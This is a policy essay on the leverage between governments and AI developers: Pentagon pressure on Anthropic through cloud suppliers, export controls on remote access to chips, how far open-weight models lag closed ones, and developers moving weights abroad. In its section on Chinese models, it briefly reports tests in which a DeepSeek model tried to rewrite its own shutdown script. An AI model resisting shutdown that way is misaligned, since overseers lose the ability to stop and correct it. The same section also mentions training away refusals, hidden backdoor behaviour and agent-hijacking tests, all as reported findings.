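In June 2026 a report by Amazon's researchers led to the export control on Fable 5. According to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*, the research showed that the model could find flaws in Amazon's own security software, which would worry any company. Amazon is unlikely to have been trying to hurt a competitor, because it was selling Fable 5 too. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* notes that customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft got the model back only after Anthropic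 restored it on its own services.

Whatever Amazon intended, it had given officials information they lacked about a product made by a developer it supplies. Cloud companies and large customers test models closely before relying on them, so this could easily happen again. A developer can't prevent this without keeping its best models from the companies it most needs.

### Hegseth's order to contractors

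Pentagon officials were considering a ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic at least eleven days before Hegseth announced it. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), published on February 16, reported that anyone who wanted military business might have to cut ties with the company, and quoted a senior official as saying the Pentagon would "make sure they pay a price for forcing our hand like this".

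Hegseth's order covered every "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the military, which plainly included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Read literally, it stopped them from renting Anthropic computing power, selling it chips, offering Claude to their own customers and probably investing more money in it. Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) adds that, under Hegseth's order, a company that used Claude in its customer service chatbot could not have been a defense contractor. One brief in the case called the government's measures "attempted corporate murder", and Lin thought that even if they were not murder, they would cripple Anthropic.

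A cloud company facing such an order has to weigh what it would lose by complying and by refusing, and how likely the government is to carry out the threat. Suppose its military work is worth 10 and its business with the developer is worth 6. If it is certain to lose the military work by keeping the developer, it drops the developer. If it thinks the chance is one in two, its expected loss from keeping the developer is 5, less than the 6 it would lose by dropping it, so it is better off waiting.

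Amazon had a lot of money at stake in both its government work and its holding in Anthropic. It shares the Pentagon's main cloud contract, which has a ceiling of $9 billion, with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and it has other government work as well. Its Anthropic holding was worth several times the $8 billion it had paid, because investors now valued Anthropic at $380 billion. The threat to expel Amazon was also hard to believe, because Maven ran on Amazon's cloud during a war with Iran and the Pentagon would have had to expel Microsoft and Google too.

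### How the order collapsed

The large cloud companies did not quickly defend Anthropic. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia did not answer the Inquirer's questions the day after the order. They could stay silent at little risk because Hegseth had cited no law and the formal designation had not yet come.

The designation turned out to be much narrower. Hegseth's letter under the 2010 law covered products and services that the Pentagon bought for certain sensitive systems and did not mention contractors' other business. Dario Amodei said on March 5 that it "plainly" applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts.

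Sherry reports in *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* that Microsoft's lawyers reached the same conclusion. The company said it could keep offering Claude to everyone except the Pentagon and keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. Google said much the same. Legal scholars told the New York Times, in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), that the Pentagon could not stop contractors from investing in Anthropic either. Alan Rozenshtein called the language about commercial activity "flatly illegal".

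At a hearing on March 24, the government gave up the broad version. Its lawyer, Eric Hamilton, agreed that Hegseth's post had no legal effect and said the Pentagon did not intend to drop contractors for using Claude in unrelated work. Lin asked why, in that case, Hegseth had posted it, and Hamilton answered "I don't know", according to Law&Crime's *Pete Hegseth ran right into 'classic' violation of Constitution with 'Orwellian' directive*.

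Two days later, Lin's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the Pentagon from enforcing the ban or sending contractors instructions to carry it out. Anthropic had to post a bond of only $100, which would compensate the other side if the order proved wrong. In its August ruling against the ban, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the ban a "secondary boycott", meaning a boycott of companies for dealing with the real target.

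On May 1 the Pentagon signed AI contracts with seven companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). Four of them, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, were investors in Anthropic and had kept doing business with both it and the Pentagon.

Anthropic still lost some intermediaries under the narrow designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) noted that Palantir would have to remove Claude from Maven. In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law. Lawyers at Blank Rome then suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A small contractor may find it cheaper to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that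 no programmer used it on a Pentagon job. Companies with no stake in Anthropic may therefore give Hegseth part of what he wanted without being ordered to.

The cloud companies gave Anthropic useful but limited support. Microsoft filed a brief asking Judge Lin to block the designation, which threatened Microsoft's own products. None of the big investors made its own Pentagon work conditional on Anthropic's two limits, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. They defended their right to do business with Anthropic but left it to argue for those limits by itself.

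### When intermediaries have given in

Other governments, and the US itself, have often had more success with intermediaries. In the clearest case, a 2024 US law barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless its Chinese parent sold it, with fines of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the fines could have reached $850 billion. Apple and Google removed the app when the law took effect in January 2025.

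President Trump then promised not to enforce the law. Oracle, which hosted TikTok's American data, relied on his word almost immediately. Apple and Google waited until February, when they had written assurance from the attorney general that they would face no penalty. Both had good reason to hesitate, because many lawyers doubted that a president could waive the law.

Threatening a company's employees can also work. In September 2021, Apple and Google removed a Russian voting app on the first day of a parliamentary election. Allies of Alexei Navalny, the jailed opposition leader, had designed it to direct voters to the candidates most likely to beat the ruling party. Russian officials said the app was illegal and, according to press reports, had threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff.

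It is harder to tell why an intermediary gave in when officials only asked. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers. Attorney General Pam Bondi said she had demanded the removal, while Apple said law enforcement had told it about safety risks. ICEBlock's developer denied that the app endangered officers and sued, arguing that the government had coerced Apple into suppressing lawful speech. In a 2024 case about insurers that dealt with the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. But coercion is difficult to prove if the company says it made the decision independently.

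App stores matter less to an AI developer than to TikTok. DeepSeek's website kept working after its app disappeared from Italian stores, and businesses that build Claude into their software get it from Anthropic or a cloud company. Two disputes over Microsoft's cloud services in 2025 are therefore closer comparisons.

The first began when Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions made it illegal for American companies to provide Khan with services. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had canceled his email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to Khan's "disconnection". It remains unclear who cut him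 off and whether the court had a real choice. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

In the second dispute, Microsoft withdrew some services from a foreign military unit without any government telling it to. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic surveillance agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Sources in the unit said the recordings had helped it choose targets for airstrikes in Gaza. Because the data belonged to a customer, Microsoft did not look at it, but the company's own business records supported parts of the report. Microsoft did not confirm the claim about airstrikes. In September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services because the unit had broken Microsoft's ban on mass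 surveillance of civilians. Israeli officials said the loss did not harm their operations, and the Guardian reported that the unit had quickly moved the data out.

Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance resembles one of the two limits Anthropic wanted from the Pentagon. But Microsoft could enforce its ban because it ran the service, while Anthropic could neither see what the Pentagon did with Claude nor switch off the copies the Pentagon used. A cloud company may therefore have more control over a military's use of AI than the developer whose model it runs.

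### Know-your-customer rules

Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers would work like those for banks, which have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious payments. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any that trained large AI models that could help hackers. The administration left office without finishing the rule.

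The rule the Commerce Department issued in November 2026 instead makes chip exports depend on how the foreign data center will use the chips. Chip exporters and data centers must check whether companies from China or certain other restricted countries own or control their customers. The export requires a license if the data center will provide such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles.

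By that measure an H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips with the same score to train its V3 model in 2024. Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centers count as one, which makes it harder to spread the work over several small sites. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. Online retailers and social media companies need systems that recommend products or videos to users, and the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted those systems.

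The rule seems to leave a large gap. It applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia appears to fall outside it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says the rule narrows but does not completely reverse the bureau's old position that cloud computing is not an export.

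The U.S. House of Representatives' Remote Access Security Act would close the gap by letting the Commerce Department control a foreigner's use of an item over a network, wherever the item is. The commerce secretary would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules but would not need their approval.

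The House bill applies to any item under American export law, which can include software and technology, although its sponsors were thinking of chips. It could therefore reach the customers of an American developer. If the bill had been law in June 2026, Howard Lutnick could have tried to show that Fable 5 was a controlled item and that using the model posed a serious risk. He would not have needed to treat its use as an export.

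According to Freshfields, the department could choose to regulate a wide range of items or just a few. The Senate version is narrower. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), a release from Senator Dave McCormick's office, describes it as covering access through "cloud infrastructure", which may leave out an ordinary chatbot subscription. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, describes the Senate's definition as too narrow even for cloud computing.

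The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. The Senate had not voted on it by August, and there has been no sign of a vote since. An earlier version, introduced in 2024, stalled in the Senate, and this one will expire in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts.

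Supporters of the bill also want to require cloud providers to check their customers. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that a ban on remote access needs both know-your-customer controls and clear enforcement powers. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department but not require them to, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). A provider has little reason to report a suspicious customer that it earns money from.

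For the government, one advantage of such rules over Hegseth's order is that they specify what a cloud company must do and what happens if it doesn't. Amazon can't keep a prohibited customer by arguing that the rule wasn't meant seriously. Applied to American developers, the checks would mainly give officials information. A provider that has to know who rents thousands of chips, and for what, can tell the government when a developer begins an unusually large training run.

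### Can a developer protect itself?

A long contract helps a developer if a supplier is tempted to sell its chips to someone who pays more. It doesn't help much against a valid government order, because cloud contracts normally let the provider suspend service when the law requires it. The contract may help more politically, since a cloud company that has built data centers for a developer and expects ten years of payments will lobby hard before it gives up the customer.

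Using several suppliers protects a developer only if the same order can't reach them all. Suppose a developer gets a third of its computing power from each of three cloud companies. It keeps two-thirds if one company drops it, but nothing if all three obey an order to military contractors. Anthropic's five suppliers are all American, so having several protects it much better from Amazon deciding to drop it than from the US government. It does give Anthropic more large companies with a reason to resist such an order.

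The US would find it only slightly harder to reach a supplier in another country. Any large data center abroad probably uses American chips, and the US could refuse to license more of them. The developer would also have to worry about the host state.

Designing its own chips would free a developer from Nvidia's prices and shortages. OpenAI is working on a chip with Broadcom, but it will still need an outside manufacturer, most likely TSMC, and a data center to put the chip in. Anthropic already uses chips designed by Google and Amazon, which make it less dependent on Nvidia but more dependent on those two companies.

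SpaceX has gone furthest in reducing its dependence on cloud providers. It owns the data centers that train Grok, so no cloud company can cut off its access to them. But SpaceX depends on the US government for launch contracts and permission to fly its rockets, so officials who wanted something from its AI business could pressure it directly, without going through a supplier.

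## How far do open-weight models weaken a developer's bargaining position?

A government can look for another model that does the same job instead of pressuring a developer's suppliers. Unlike a new social network, the replacement is useful even if nobody else has switched to it.

Another advantage of an open-weight model is that nobody can withdraw it once it is published. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone within hours of a letter from the Commerce Department. Moonshot, a Beijing company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on July 27, 2026, and could not switch it off for everyone now even if the Chinese government told it to, because other people have copies on their own machines. How much this helps a government in a dispute depends first on how good the open models are.

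### How many months behind?

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months. They take a leading open model, find a closed model that performed about as well, and count the time between the two releases. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average since January 2026 at four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A statistical model estimates how hard each test is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then finds the level of ability that best explains each model's results.

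The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Scores for individual models are much less certain. Epoch AI gave Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 a score of 152 in April, with a range of 148 to 159. At the top of that range, it would have equaled GPT-5.5, which came out three days later.

The gap is wider for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026, when the best open model was GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, another Chinese company. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, that summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on a set of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would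 take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a Claude model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

The US government's testing body, CAISI, has reported similar figures. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best closed models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and that in hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

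The largest estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones comes from an analysis of 17 benchmarks, or standard tests. For each benchmark, it measures the time between a closed model first reaching a certain score and an open model doing the same. The lag was four to six months on tests with published questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

| Measurement | What it covers | Gap in months |
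|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Public tests | 4–6 |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Private tests | 8–10 |

Private tests probably give larger gaps because a developer can train its model, deliberately or not, on public questions or tasks very like them. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. The model scored 75 percent against Claude Opus 4.8's 87 percent on a public programming test, and 42 percent against 61 percent on CAISI's own private one. Private tests may be a little unfair to open models, though. Testers who don't want to send secret questions to a Chinese company often run the model through another host, and a faulty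 installation can lower its score.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) calculated that Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind the US frontier on an index that heavily weights everyday programming and agent tasks. The same model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index. It beat Fable 5 in web design tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), but the broader measurements don't support that headline.

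It is hard to tell whether open models are catching up. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that open models took eight and a half months to match the first "reasoning" model of 2024, but only five to six months to match the models that began the current wave of AI agents in late 2025. These figures measure how quickly open developers copy a breakthrough but not how far closed developers have since advanced, which may be why Edwards and Emberson found the gap widening slightly.

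### Models the public can't buy

All these figures compare models that outsiders could test, but leading developers keep stronger ones to themselves for a while. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026. The company announced it on April 7 but sold nothing comparable to the public until Fable 5 on June 9. Counting from Fable 5's release therefore misses about three and a half months. Chinese developers also seem to spend less time on safety testing before release, and scaling01 thinks this difference could hide another month.

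Ordinary customers can't buy models like Mythos, so they lose nothing if they can't replace them. But the US government gets early access to such models, so it would give up more by falling back on open models than the published gaps suggest. By scaling01's central forecasts, Moonshot and Z.ai will match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, almost nine months after its announcement.

### What it takes to run a substitute

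Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. The model uses only 104 billion of them at each step, but all of them have to be in the chips' memory. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, almost all the memory of ten large AI chips with 288 gigabytes each. Moonshot therefore publishes most of the weights in a compressed form that takes about half a byte per parameter, which reduces the total to roughly 1.6 terabytes. AMD has shown the model running on a single server with eight of its chips, which leaves about 700 gigabytes for conversations in progress.

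One server is enough to try the model or serve a small office. For regular service, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, according to Northflank, which sells hosting. If each chip costs $50,000, 64 cost $3.2 million, while the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million. A large ministry would need many such clusters, but hardware is unlikely to stop a rich government from running the model.

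Getting the chips may be harder than paying for them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the world's capacity to run models is growing threefold to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. The chips most governments would buy also need an American export license. An open model makes a state less dependent on the developer but does little to reduce its reliance on the US government for chips.

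The government also takes over work that a closed developer does for its customers. It needs engineers to keep the model running, a security team to examine the model and the software around it, and time to test every program that used the old one. A skilled office can set up and assess a model quickly. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights, ran them on its own cloud servers, and repeated some of Z.ai's published tests to check its setup. Its assessment is dated three weeks after the release. Serving thousands of officials on a classified network would take far longer. The Pentagon needed more than seven months to replace Claude, even though its new suppliers had staff to help.

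Once a model is running, it can be cheap to use. At the developers' list prices, one attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### When a few months matter

An older model is good enough for much office work. A model that could translate a letter or summarize a report well last winter still can, and the official who uses it may never notice that a better one exists. Programmers are more likely to notice differences between models. Although Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, they preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

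A few months matter much more in computer security. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could build attacks on vulnerable copies of V8, a component of the Chrome browser, using 41 known flaws. Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code they like. The best American models managed it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On a simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the American models got past step 28. A ministry that tested its defenses with Kimi K3 might wrongly think it was safe from an attacker with a better model.

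An older model can be enough for an attacker to exploit the delay between when developers publish a security fix and when users receive it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

Closed models' lead over open-weight models is very valuable to defenders, but only for a while. Defenders can use this time, which AISI calls preparation time, to find and repair flaws before anyone who downloads an open-weight model can exploit them. A developer with a leading closed model, as Anthropic had with Mythos, therefore has only months to use its leverage. Those months may be getting more valuable, however. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guesses that Kimi K3 is about six months behind and argues that each month now contains more progress than it used to.

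### Did customers switch in June?

The 18 days when Fable 5 was offline could have shown how readily customers turn to open models, but nobody seems to have published figures on where its users went. Many probably switched to Anthropic's older models, which stayed available. Economists can't compare one country with its neighbors, as they did for Italy's ChatGPT ban, because every country lost Fable 5 on the same night. Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 four days after the shutdown, so any rise in its use might just reflect the quality of the new model.

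Open models spread quickly that summer. In August Cloutier and colleagues described the previous two months as the models' breakout. Fireworks, which hosts open models for other companies, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. That was twice what OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March. Some of the new customers may have wanted protection against another shutdown, but lower prices and better models would explain the growth just as well.

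Downloads have grown too. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that Chinese open-weight language models have passed 10 billion downloads. Xinhua is the Chinese state news agency, and downloads are a poor measure of use because automated systems fetch the same model repeatedly. The number of models built on them is a better sign, and Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counted more than 100,000 that others had derived from Alibaba's Qwen.

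### The Pentagon chose closed models

Scores from early 2026 help explain why the Pentagon replaced Claude with other closed models. The rival companies that accepted its terms had models as good as Claude. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex 156 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157. Kimi K2.5, one of the best open models, scored 148. If the Pentagon wanted an American open model, it could have used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but that scored 141, about the same as a Claude model from a year earlier.

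Open models could still have mattered if those rivals had refused, because a government that objects to a developer's limits on use can avoid them by using an open model. The Pentagon could have run one on its own machines without having to call anyone for permission during an operation. It could also have trained away the model's refusals, which is fairly easy for anyone who has the weights.

In the bargaining model, a fallback affects the deal even if nobody uses it. Suppose a developer's model is worth 100 to a government and the developer would get 10 by selling its capacity to someone else.

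| Government's best substitute | Its outside option | Government gets | Developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45 | 55 |
| An open model, after the cost of running it | 60 | 75 | 25 |
| A rival closed model on acceptable terms | 80 | 85 | 15 |

If a good closed rival is available, as was roughly the case for the Pentagon, the open model makes no difference. Without one, the open model raises the government's share from 45 to 75. Open models therefore set a minimum on what a government can get if every closed developer insists on the same limits or the government can't buy from any of them. The figure of 60 is generous for finding software flaws and probably too low for office work.

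Open-weight models also help a government that only regulates AI, since blocking a closed chatbot hurts local companies less if they can run a similar open model.

### Doubts about Chinese models

The best open models are Chinese, and many governments don't want to depend on them. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security issued an order restricting DeepSeek and its models in civilian agency purchasing. Brand and Lambert (2026) note in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that it isn't clear how the order affects models that other companies have adapted from DeepSeek's models or trained on their answers.

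Running the weights domestically keeps users' data out of China, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. A developer could train a model to behave badly in rare situations, and nobody knows how to detect such behavior reliably by inspecting trillions of weights. Ordinary faults are a more immediate problem. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the research group Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's filters and 12 percent with them. A government that runs the weights itself doesn't get those filters and would have to build its own.

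CAISI tried 31 publicly known methods of hijacking an AI agent through emails and documents, and none worked on GLM-5.2. But the model never refused to help build software attacks, and it answered sensitive questions about biology more often than American models did. Those weaknesses matter less to a government that controls who can use the model than they do to the public.

Governments can also use American open models, which Brand and Lambert describe as making a comeback in the fall of 2026. If these models come within a few months of the closed models' capabilities, the US and its allies will have a fallback they trust. Until then, Malaysia and Brazil, which may be willing to use Kimi, have a better fallback than the Pentagon does.

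### Will Chinese developers keep publishing weights?

Chinese developers have good reasons to give their models away. Luong argues that widespread use brings improvements from outside, which attract more users, and that openness helps companies short of chips stay close to the leaders. In July 2026, however, the Chinese government talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government has not decided how to balance openness and control. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect it to allow unrestricted release of basic models, review the most capable ones, and keep the most sensitive in China.

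In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers foreign deployment of models that contain restricted technology but not their use through websites and apps. The United States took the opposite position in June, when Howard Lutnick treated a foreigner's use of Fable 5 as an export. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models under the new system by October 22, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The rules look like a formality for now, but the government can later refuse licenses.

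Under a policy DeepSeek published on December 3, a model approved for its website needs separate approval before the company can publish the weights. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the best model people can already download and with the leading closed models. If it wants to avoid adding much danger, it may hold back the models that would close the gap between the two.

American chip controls could also slow the releases. Z.ai had planned to publish GLM-5.5 in November, but KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) reports, citing insiders, that it may slip into 2027. Moonshot's next flagship might not come until mid-2027 if the company loses all access to rented chips abroad. The November rule on remote access to chips may therefore weaken the fallback of every government that buys from an American developer.

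If developers stopped releasing open-weight models, existing copies would keep working, but a model that is four months behind closed models today would be sixteen months behind in a year. It could still summarize reports, but a government looking for flaws in its own software would have to go back to the developers of closed models.

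## Can a developer move its weights out of a state's reach, or withhold them?

The weights of a closed model are as easy to copy as those of an open one. A developer that expected trouble from its government could send them to another country in less than an hour, or it could keep them and refuse to supply a customer or a whole region. Neither option has given developers much leverage so far, because most of the company stays behind when the weights are sent abroad, and a government that loses access to one model can usually find another.

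### What the file leaves behind

Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes (22.4 trillion bits) without compression. A link that carries 10 billion bits per second, which is ordinary for a data center, can send that much in about 37 minutes. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the published files at 1.56 terabytes, which would take about 21 minutes.

Running one copy of a model takes little hardware. Google Cloud runs Kimi K3 on two machines with 16 chips in total, so a copy could be answering questions in a new country on the day it arrived, though only for a small number of people. To continue abroad with a business the size of Anthropic's, a developer would need far more chips, which the US could refuse to license.

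The developer would also have to bring its customers and the people who know how to train the next version. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the American research organization RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes this know-how as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A company can't gather it in one place the way it can secure its weights on a few servers. A developer that left its researchers behind would have a good product but little ability to improve it.

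### Moving a copy abroad

Developers already have copies of their models abroad, because cloud companies run them from data centers in Europe and Asia. Those copies didn't help Anthropic in June 2026, because Howard Lutnick's letter went to people in the US who could switch the models off everywhere, and they obeyed.

Sending weights to another country is plainly an export, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, giving a foreigner in the United States access to them probably is too. Since weights are no longer on the US control list, an American developer can probably send its own to most countries without a license, unless the Commerce Department sends it another letter like the one in June. American export law also applies to sending American technology from one foreign country to another. Anyone who willfully breaks that law can go to prison for up to 20 years, which matters to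 executives who live in California.

A developer could instead try to become a foreign company by selling itself to one. The US government reviews such purchases for national security risks, and the president can block them.

No developer is known to have moved its weights abroad to escape its home state. If one did, the receiving country would probably gain more than the developer, because it would have a frontier model on its territory, owned by a company that couldn't safely return home. The nearest precedents are two disputes over Chinese technology, and neither involved the weights of a frontier model.

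### TikTok's algorithm

In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Two weeks later China added technology for personalized recommendations to its export control list. ByteDance then needed the Chinese government's permission to sell TikTok's recommendation algorithm, even though the app was already running in the US.

According to Fortune (2026), the American law of 2024 bars ByteDance and TikTok's new American owners from working together to run a recommendation algorithm. The US wanted the algorithm cut off from ByteDance, while China insisted that it stay under Chinese control.

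The US and Chinese governments approved a deal in January 2026, according to Semafor's *China, US sign off on TikTok US spinoff* (2026). ByteDance kept just under 20 percent of a new American venture, and Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX took 15 percent each, Fortune (2026) reports. ByteDance licenses the algorithm to the venture rather than selling it, and the venture retrains it on American users' data.

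Trivium China (2026), a research firm, cites a memo in which TikTok's chief executive said ByteDance would keep the intellectual property and collect a fee. Trivium concludes that ByteDance gave up little and got better terms than Apple has in China, where a company owned by a local government holds the data of Apple's Chinese users. FDD (2026), which wanted a more complete separation, thinks the Chinese government can still influence what Americans see on the app.

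The US got new majority owners for TikTok's US business, but a license from ByteDance seems hard to reconcile with a ban on any cooperation over the algorithm. China kept the technology in Chinese hands for more than five years, even though it had no control over the American servers that ran it, because ByteDance is a Chinese company and remained subject to Chinese law. ByteDance may also have welcomed the export control, since it uses similar technology in its Chinese app, Douyin, and did not want to sell it to a competitor.

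### Manus tries to leave China

The developer of Manus, an AI agent that can browse the web and write code to complete a task, became a test case for whether a Chinese company could leave China. It released Manus in March 2025. *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期* (宋, 2026) reports that the company moved its headquarters to Singapore a few months later and dismissed most of its roughly 120 staff in China. One attraction of Singapore was access to American models such as Claude. On December 29 Meta announced that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion.

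Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Chinese officials called Manus founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to Beijing for meetings in March 2026 and then barred them from leaving the country. Their former employees kept working at Meta's office in Singapore. On April 27 China's main economic planning agency banned the foreign investment and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. Its statement was one line long, according to Crellin (2026) in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

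Gordon's *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (2026) described it as unclear how Meta could undo its purchase of Manus, and The Next Web (2026) pointed out in June that Manus's investors had already received their money. In August some of those investors bought the company back for $2 billion. Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) reports that Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, took over the stake of Benchmark, an American firm, and became the largest shareholder. Manus also said it would delete data that some users had generated since the day Meta announced the deal, partly to satisfy regulators, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). By early September, Manus was operating under its founders again, according to Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent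 Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026).

China therefore reversed a completed sale of a Singapore-based company to a California-based one. It could do this without seizing any servers because the founders were within its reach. Manus also lost its head start because of the dispute. In 宋's view, the company ended up with less say than anyone else involved, and the large developers spent those eight months building agents into their own products.

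Manus is an imperfect guide to what would happen to a frontier developer. It ran on other companies' models, so it had no weights of its own worth blocking from export. The founders also went to Beijing when officials called them. If they had stayed in Singapore, China would have had to pressure Meta or the company's Chinese investors, and it might have settled for less.

China has since expanded its power over such deals. According to The Next Web, new rules let regulators block AI transactions that involve technology, talent or intellectual property of Chinese origin, wherever the company is incorporated. A Chinese founder who wants to be able to sell to an American company would probably have to leave China before building anything valuable.

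### When a state holds its own copy

A government that has a copy of the weights on its own systems is safe from a sudden cutoff, as the Pentagon apparently was when its dispute with Anthropic began. The copy is most useful on the first day of a dispute, when it is still close to the best model available.

After that, the copy becomes outdated. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months in general ability and six to seven months in hacking, so if a developer stops supplying updates, anyone can download a model that matches the copy in each area after roughly those delays.

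A competitor can also train an equal model with less computing power as time passes. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The last column of the table assumes that this rate has continued.

| Age of the frozen copy | Best downloadable model in general ability | Best downloadable model in hacking | Computing power needed to train an equal model |
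|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4 months behind | 6–7 months behind | 100% |
| 4 months | Equal | 2–3 months behind | 71% |
| 7 months | 3 months ahead | Equal or just ahead | 55% |
| 1 year | 8 months ahead | 5–6 months ahead | 35% |
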